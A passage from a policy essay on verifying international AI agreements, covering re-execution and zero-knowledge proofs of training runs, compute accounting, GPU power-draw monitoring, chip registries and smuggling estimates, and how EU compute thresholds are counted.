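To do any of this, the verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside. The developer brings the files, the cluster repeats the chosen segments, and only the verdict is released. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the same cluster could be used to confirm a model's architecture or its reported test results, but that practical security problems could make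 the arrangement difficult. The cluster's chips must also behave enough like the original ones for the results to be comparable.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split a long sum among many small processes and often add the parts in whatever order they finish, because this is faster. Two repetitions of the same training run therefore give increasingly different results, even when nobody cheats.

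This is why proof-of-learning needs the tolerance ε, and a forger can exploit any tolerance the verifier allows. Hashes can't be used to compare the results either, because a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash. The remedy is deterministic computation, in which the same inputs always give exactly the same output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips, so at least one leading developer has done this for a large model.

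Determinism slows training more on NVIDIA's chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports tests on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, trained on eight H100s. Determinism slowed training by 1.6 per cent when the training texts were 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), 3.9 per cent at 4,096 tokens and 8.2 per cent at 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from calculating the gradients of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

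Deterministic settings could slow a larger run more. Developers often split single matrix multiplications across the chips in a server, which must then exchange data to combine the results. For large messages, the deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested reduced the speed of this exchange by 64 to 89 per cent. They expect much of the delay to overlap with other work, and think a purpose-built routine could remove it, but nobody has tested either expectation on a full run.

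Chips also occasionally produce wrong results without signaling an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips, would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. An honest developer will therefore sometimes fail an exact comparison, and a dishonest developer who fails one can blame the hardware. The researchers list telling these cases apart as an unsolved problem.

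### Proofs that keep the data secret

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also relies on reproducible re-execution, and it requires the developer to trust the auditor with the data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a trainer could use one to show that training followed a public algorithm while keeping the data private. The verifier sees only the proof and a commitment to the data, such as a Merkle root.

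To make such a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The prover then answers random challenges that anyone with wrong values would almost certainly fail. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is very slow. Their example is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single LoRA step takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

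Proofs are slow for several reasons. AI chips are built for fast, rough arithmetic on short numbers, whereas the proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers that may be 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

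The field has nonetheless moved quickly. *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, could prove a batch update in under a second for a network with 10 million weights. The LoRA proofs handle models about a thousand times larger, but cover only fine-tuning.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for the type of model behind chatbots. They instead prove that the finished model reaches a claimed score on texts chosen by the auditor. This took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof also gives no evidence of how the model came about, so a stolen model would pass as easily as one the prover had trained.

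### A design for very large runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining re-execution with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer would still do the re-execution on its own chips, and would use the proofs to show the auditor that selected parts of the result are correct. Their design is for pre-training, the first and usually longest phase, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. It assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token.

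Before the run, the developer writes a complete specification of one training step, including the model's layers, the order of every addition and the rule for choosing the next batch. In the notation of the Merkle tree example, the developer then publishes

H( H(specification) + Merkle root of the data + Merkle root of the starting weights ).

The specification itself stays secret, so the auditor doesn't learn the model's design beyond the number of layers and the approximate size.

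During the run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step and publish the Merkle roots in a chain. But the developer produces all of these hashes, and could in principle publish a consistent set for a run that never happened. The design therefore has the auditor install taps on the cables between the servers to record hashes of the data that pass through. Servers in a large run have to exchange results at every step, so a run that took place leaves a record that the developer did not produce.

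A simpler version would use programmable network cards that sign their own reports, but it would require trusting the cards' manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this version weaker against a well-resourced opponent and suggest it only for early use.

The auditor freezes the chain of hashes, then reveals a random seed that determines which steps and values to examine. A hash of the seed, published before the run, shows that the auditor did not choose the seed afterwards. The developer loads the saved weights for a selected step, runs the step again and feeds the intermediate results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program on secret inputs and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program checks that each selected value belongs to a Merkle root from the original run, recalculates the value from its inputs and, if the value travelled between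 servers, compares it with the tap's record.

The proof follows the chip's own rounding rules. Earlier systems first convert the model to a simpler number format, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed. Matching the chip's rounding exactly prevents the use of some mathematical shortcuts for checking a matrix multiplication, because those shortcuts add the numbers in a different order. The auditor therefore has to sample individual entries of the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest sampling 4,605 entries for each matrix. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability that the sample misses all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

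The developer would produce proofs at three points:

- At the start, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. This *genesis proof* shows that the committed specification, data and starting weights work together on real hardware.
- During or after the run, the developer answers challenges about individual steps with *in-training step proofs*. These show that the selected results follow from the committed procedure and match the taps' records.
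- The developer can also commit in advance to limits on the run, such as a maximum number of operations or no reinforcement learning, and prove at each challenge that the run has stayed within them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this an *ex-ante attestation*.

For a limit on total FLOPs, the proof carries a running count. If F(t) is the total after step t, then

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, and F(t) must not exceed the declared maximum.

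The program calculates the number of operations in a step from the specification, without using the uncalibrated counters on the chips. A developer could still try to understate the total by using a larger model, more steps or more data than declared. A wider model has more weights than the specification allows, so its Merkle tree has the wrong shape, and extra layers break the chain of intermediate results. The number of exchanges that the taps record reveals extra steps.

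An outsider can detect extra data by sampling training steps. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps uses uncommitted data. By the sampling formula, the chance of detecting this with n checks is 1 − α⁻ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance of detection needs seven checks if the developer doubled the data and 49 if it added 10 per cent.

### What it would cost, and what it leaves out

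Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic computation | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate that assumes a better hashing routine |
| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
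| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges | About $326,000 | Estimate |

The total is about 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget. Only the slowdown from determinism is based on a measurement, and applying that result to a model almost sixty times larger, on two thousand times as many chips, is a big extrapolation. The figure for the proofs depends on an assumed speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

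They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Thirteen research and engineering problems remain. The riskiest is proving the calculation of gradients in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a complete language model. Their first target is a model with only a million weights, and they acknowledge that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. The taps also need work, because the order in which data travel between servers depends on the settings of NVIDIA's communication software, and no stable public description exists that would let an auditor match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model.

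The design does not yet cover several common features of the largest runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which are selected as the program runs, so the specification can't state the whole computation in advance. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because the training data are the model's own output. In a run spread over several data centres, different organisations may control the connections between them, and the auditor may not be able to tap them all. The taps also miss traffic between chips within a server.

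Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as additions to the design, not reasons to replace it. They may be right, but until someone makes the additions, the design suits only runs simpler than those many leading developers now carry out.

### Why another estimate is 500,000-fold

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000-fold. Most of the large gap between this estimate and the lower one, published about a year apart, comes from sampling rather than a breakthrough in cryptography. The higher figure applies to proofs of the whole computation, while the lower one covers the developer's extra work during training plus proofs of a small selection of results.

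The new design's own figures give a similar estimate if the sampling is removed. A proof of one full step costs about $14,000, even though it covers only a sample of the entries in each matrix. Proving all 100,000 steps of the example run this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Proving every entry would multiply that cost by at least 80,000, bringing it to more than a million times the training budget. A full proof of a large training run is therefore still far out of reach.

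Sampling weakens the guarantee. If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance that all the checks miss is about 1 in 23,000. That is good enough to deter most cheating, but far less certain than cryptographers usually expect a proof to be. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their method "detection-grade". A single false step in a run of 100,000 would escape 1,000 checks 99 per cent of the time, and the developer could use that step to swap in weights from another run. The design therefore seems to need a test of every transition, like the one in proof-of-training-data.

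For an agreement between states, the sampling method also works only if the developer keeps its evidence. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a hundred steps need 81 terabytes. The developer can't store every step of a long run, so it would have to regenerate older ones exactly from checkpoints or let the auditor examine the run in stages before deleting anything. If the developer can't produce the material for a selected step, the auditor has to count that as a failure, because a developer that cheated could otherwise claim to have lost the steps that would expose it.

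A mathematically valid proof can support a false conclusion if the program inside it has a bug. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* demonstrated this in 2026 with a forged proof that passed Google's unpatched verification code.

### What a successful check certifies

If the checks succeed, the verifier can conclude, with a stated chance of error, that these weights came from running this procedure on this data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "execution-conformance". The verifier can then answer the second of the five questions about a certified claim, whether the recorded event happened, with much better evidence than the developer's signature.

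The conclusion applies to the files the developer committed to, even if those files are mislabeled, so someone still has to examine the data, either in a trusted cluster or with an agreed program whose result the developer proves. The auditor in this protocol also does not measure the model's performance, so a useless model and a dangerous one can both pass. A proof about one run also cannot rule out another run on machines the auditor does not know about.

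## Can records show that no other training took place?

Training records that pass every check still can't rule out a second run elsewhere. They can be authentic and accurate but incomplete, meaning that some relevant activity is missing.

Many rules depend on complete records. A state that promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations is making a claim about all its computers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the test case of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance, and undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. The most serious breach of such an agreement would be a run with no record.

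A developer can prove that a file is absent from a dataset because the Merkle root fixes the whole list of files. Nobody has a comparable list of everything the world's computers have done, so a verifier has to build one by counting chips and accounting for their time. This can fail if counted chips do undeclared work or if some chips were never counted.

### Accounting for the time of known chips

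*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the term compute accounting for the first part of the problem. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then tries to show that too little time is left over for a violation:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of checked workloads

For example, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If checked workloads account for 95 per cent of them, 4.4 million remain. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the remaining chip-hours are enough for 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If checked workloads account for only 90 per cent, the remainder is enough for 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Even the smaller remainder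 would be enough to cross it if a hidden job ran at more than about 63 per cent of full speed.

Unexplained computing time at different sites also adds up. If a developer split one run between two such data centres, each with 95 per cent of its time explained, the run could exceed the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might be combined in this way, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

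A verifier therefore has to check nearly all the chip-hours. It can check declared training runs by re-executing them if the developer has kept the checkpoints. But data centres also spend much of their time running finished models for users (inference) and some of it idle. An entry for three million chip-hours of inference could conceal training, and rerunning a sample of that inference would expose users' conversations to whoever reran it. Researchers have therefore studied whether an instrument outside the chip could check such entries.

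### What an electricity meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, and the operator can't rewrite the readings of a meter that the verifier owns. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested estimating a data centre's operations from its energy use, but cautioned that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how large. The total energy E that the meter records has three parts:

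E = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

An energy meter measures only the total energy used, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation within a single number format. A reading that matches the declared work at a high energy per operation could therefore also come from the same work at a lower energy per operation plus other, undeclared work.

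They define β as the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, divided by what the chip could do in the whole period. Their worst case is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a shorter number format, in which the A100 runs up to twice as fast. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that assumes every unknown takes the value most favourable to a cheat. In a trial, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity went unnoticed, so the true limit for this chip lies between the two figures.

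The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier also repeats the declared work at the chip's original clock speed and hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in the language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues measured. But no deployable method exists for reading the clock from outside, and without one β stays near 1 even if the verifier repeats the work. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and they expect a meter on the power cable to be less precise.

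### Looking at the pattern of the current

A total leaves out the pattern of current over time, which differs between kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a verifier could use that pattern to check an operator's declaration. He clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference, reading a prompt and generating text. He also recorded undisguised training and training disguised in five ways.

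The software divides the recording into five-second windows, computes 25 features of each, and scores how much each window differs from earlier recordings of declared work. It receives no examples of training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in a separate set of recordings. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

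The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These are strong results for a first experiment, but 47 of the episodes began while an alarm was already on, and the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. With so little data on inference, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

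An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. Computing unrelated to AI also triggers it, and sorting workloads by purpose is a separate problem. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" under the IAEA's rules for nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry rather than a finding of guilt.

A verifier could also monitor the power draw of an entire data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers who studied the power meter used this method to detect training hidden in workloads declared as inference, though only in simulation.

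### A bad reference recording can fail silently

Kimpson's method uses recordings of declared work as its reference. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's own chip, so an operator who trains a model during the recording corrupts the reference.

Kimpson tested this by adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 honest windows (about half an hour) used to set the threshold. The threshold rose, and the monitor then missed every window of the disguised training that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on honest work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem.

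An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle periods out of all the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. He then left idle periods out of the recordings that describe normal work but kept them in those that set the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and stayed quiet.

This is a calibration failure, as metrologists use the term. If a supplier labels a bottle of test gas with half its true alcohol content, a breath meter adjusted to that gas will read low for every driver, even though all its printouts are authentic.

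Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that no training takes place while they record the reference. They should also record on several days, because a monitor with a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. They can then run some training on purpose to check that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the mistake with idling, since that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of open training. But it would have missed the problem with the 18 added windows, because that monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of open training while missing disguised training. The test is useful only if the trial training resembles declared work as closely as a cheat's training would. Kimpson notes a similar difficulty in checking nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare each item with a template but must first establish that the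 template is a real warhead.

### Finding chips that are not on the list

All these methods need a chip to attach the instrument to. To find the others, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because a hidden building may be hard to find and many small sites can act as one. A registry would work like this:

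missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips shown to be destroyed

A few companies make or own most of the chips, which makes the chips easier to track. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also report their location, which a verifier would check by timing their responses to servers in known places. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake these reports.

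A registry that starts today would miss the chips already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has an appendix on finding them and bringing them under monitoring. Sales estimates are too rough to account for all these chips, so the makers would have to supply serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures a chip's peak speed relative to an NVIDIA H100's. A 5 per cent error would be a million H100-equivalents. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind such figures, are much wider, with the top about twice the bottom.

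States can also look for unregistered chips without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, heat signatures, electricity data, customs records, large payments and whistleblowers, and point out that the IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections. They give at least one way to evade each method.

Satellites and electricity data work best for very large sites. The Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, 20,000 H100s would need about 31 megawatts, which is no more than some ordinary factories use, and an owner could split the chips among several buildings.

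C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used customs records to identify 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That many chips must have cost billions of dollars, so the 50 shipments can only be a tiny part of the trade.

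### What a small hidden share could train

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has estimated how much computing power might escape a serious agreement. Its *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence. According to the estimate, quoted in the discussion under the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforced its side competently. The range is an 80 per cent interval, and according to the post, members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

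Even 0.1 per cent is a lot of computing power. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would be 20,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and 100 days have 8.64 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hidden chips could therefore perform

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations,

or seven times the EU's threshold. The table applies the same calculation to larger shares.

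| Share of 20 million | Where the share comes from | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Low end, AI Futures Project | 20,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.4% | High end, AI Futures Project | 280,000 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 3.3% | Median smuggling estimate, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run on its list, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though newer models may well have used more. The hidden shares are also growing in absolute terms, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that capacity, 0.1 per cent is already more than 20,000.

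The smuggling figure counts chips that escaped one country's export controls and went to many buyers, not to one secret project. An agreement with inspectors inside China might work much better than export controls. Still, even the lowest smuggling estimate is about 1.5 per cent of the world total, just above the top of the AI Futures Project's range, so 0.1 per cent looks optimistic to me.

Known chips may leave a larger gap than unknown ones. If the lowest bound from the power-meter study, 0.059, applied to every chip in the world, the meters would leave about 6 per cent of all computing power unaccounted for, about 60 times the 0.1 per cent. This comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their figure beyond a single chip, but it suggests that a verifier shouldn't spend the whole budget looking for secret buildings.

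### How earlier agreements dealt with the remainder

Arms controllers faced such a gap in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the inspectors might do, and neither came from a seismologist's calculation. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

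Negotiators on AI could choose to ban only what they can verify. If 0.1 per cent of the 2025 chips were hidden, a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about two weeks, while one of 10²⁷ would take four years. A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore be much easier to verify than one of 10²⁵, but it would permit every run below 10²⁷.

Nuclear inspectors also keep accounts that resemble compute accounting. For each plant, they calculate

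material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The IAEA compares it with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and take stock more often than once a year.

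Accounts of declared nuclear material did not reveal Iraq's secret enrichment programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. The agency now asks whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

The comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again next year, and traces of enriched uranium can linger in a building long after the work has stopped, but a chip-hour is gone once used, and a chip that trained a secret model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, whereas a training run gives no such signal beyond its site and power supply. By the time inspectors find a hidden run, its owner may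 already have copied the weights elsewhere.

Daley adds that AI and nuclear weapons differ politically. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, because neither side could stop the other from destroying it. If a lead in AI could give one side a lasting advantage, the state that expects to be ahead has much less reason to accept inspectors. Better monitoring may not persuade it, since the access that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets the rival could exploit.

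## Does a certified compute figure measure what an agreement wants to limit?

Suppose inspectors have found every chip and checked every run, and can state how many operations went into each model. This total is the closest thing in a training record to a measurement in the metrologist's sense, and engineers have two separate methods for estimating it. It may still be only loosely related to what the parties meant to limit, just as an accurate breath-alcohol reading doesn't measure how badly someone drives.

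### Two ways to estimate the total

For a dense language model, the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Calculating the gradients takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

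C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 3.8 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The other method multiplies the chip-hours by the chips' average speed. It also converts a cloud provider's log into operations. Meta's 16,384 H100s can each perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can check whether the developer's figure is plausible.

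*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them may reveal a false report. One of the Commission's own examples has such a gap. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion weights, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's peak speed, assumes that the chips reached half of it, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the first method, that total would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the Commission's list. The chips may have run far below half speed, or they may also have done other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from, and an auditor would want to know which.

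### The thresholds in force

A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

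The threshold dates from 2023. In August 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it, and that the Commission, which can do so without new legislation, would soon tell member states about its plan to update it. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 do not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. American proposals usually use 10²⁶, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

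### Errors in the count

The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A log that is a fifth too low is therefore within the permitted error. In JCGM's terms, the 30 per cent is a target measurement uncertainty. If a developer reports anything between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the true total could be on either side of the legal threshold.

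The main errors of counting have quite different sizes:

| Source of error | Method | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reached 40 per cent of peak speed, but the log assumes 45 | Chips | 12.5 per cent too high |
| Chips used 8-bit numbers, but the log assumes 16-bit | Chips | Up to half missing |
| A hardware counter includes repeated calculations | Chips | Up to a third too high |
| The formula leaves out attention | 6ND | About 4 per cent too low for Llama at 8,192 tokens |
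| N includes the idle weights of a mixture-of-experts model | 6ND | About 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3 |

Number precision matters because the Commission counts every operation equally, however long the numbers are, and many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

Developers repeat calculations because they often discard intermediate results to save memory and then need them again later. The Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the legal compute figure. A hardware counter that accurately registered every operation would therefore give a higher figure, and someone would have to correct it.

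The formula leaves out attention, which hardly matters for short texts. The missing share is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. Llama's width is 16,384, so the share would reach two thirds at 131,072 tokens. The error is worse for mixture-of-experts models if N counts all the weights instead of only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct N of 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, while using 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

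Competent engineers can correct all of these errors, and honest ones who know the number format and the model's design should be able to stay within 30 per cent. But anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), so an inspector can't treat a counter's reading as independent of the developer.

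### What belongs to the run?

Counting a run's operations requires first deciding which operations belong to it. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also lists inclusions and exceptions, which can change the total more than most counting errors.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. To produce one trillion of those tokens, the developer had Llama 3.1 405B generate 10 trillion tokens of answers and kept the best tenth. Llama uses about two operations per weight to generate a token, so generating the 10 trillion tokens took about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

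| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus generating the answers it kept | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus generating the answers it threw away | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The same, plus training Llama | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission requires developers to count discarded synthetic data, so the correct legal total is 1.4 × 10²⁵. But it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. On a literal reading, the developer could publish all 10 trillion tokens and report 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the same model. Either way, the developer doesn't have to count Llama's training, because the Commission also exempts the parent models used in distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

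Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight, and learning from it takes 6. If a model generates ten attempts of equal length at each task and learns from one, it uses 20 operations on generation for every 6 on learning. A developer who counted only the operations that directly update the weights would report less than a quarter of the total. The Commission's wider rule for the most capable models seems to cover generating the attempts too, but it exempts training the separate reward models that often score them.

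Abandoned experiments can also use a great deal of compute. The Commission leaves them out of the count if they improve the final model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording made sense when people read the results, but it is less clear whether a developer should count the experiments when an AI agent runs them, draws the lessons and writes the next training program.

All of this uncertainty is definitional, so more accurate counting would not reduce it. Negotiators can settle it by convention, as legislators did when they fixed one ratio of blood to breath alcohol, but developers may then adapt to the convention. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. Two states would also have to agree on every exemption, because the total under one state's rules could be several times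 the total under the other's.

### Why regulators use compute anyway

The case for compute rests largely on scaling laws, the observed links between a model's size, data and training compute and its performance. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models on which larger runs clearly go with better predictions of text. They also argue on practical grounds that developers can estimate the total before training starts, that outsiders can check it without seeing the weights, and that runs above a high threshold cost so much that the rule affects only companies that can afford to comply.

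Testing models is the obvious alternative to measuring compute, but tests can miss dangers that the testers haven't thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the main trigger for this reason, while calling it an indirect measure of risk. A regulator can also act on a compute figure before there is a dangerous model to test.

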